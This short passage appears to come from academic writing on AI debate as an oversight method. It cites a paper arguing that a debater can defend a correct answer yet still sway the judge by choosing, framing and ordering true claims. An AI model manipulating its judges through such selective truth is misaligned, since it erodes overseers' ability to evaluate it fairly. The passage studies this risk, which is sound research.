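Even if all these premises held, they would support only the correctness of the agent's answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can defend a correct answer and still influence the judge by choosing which true claims to make and how to frame and order them.
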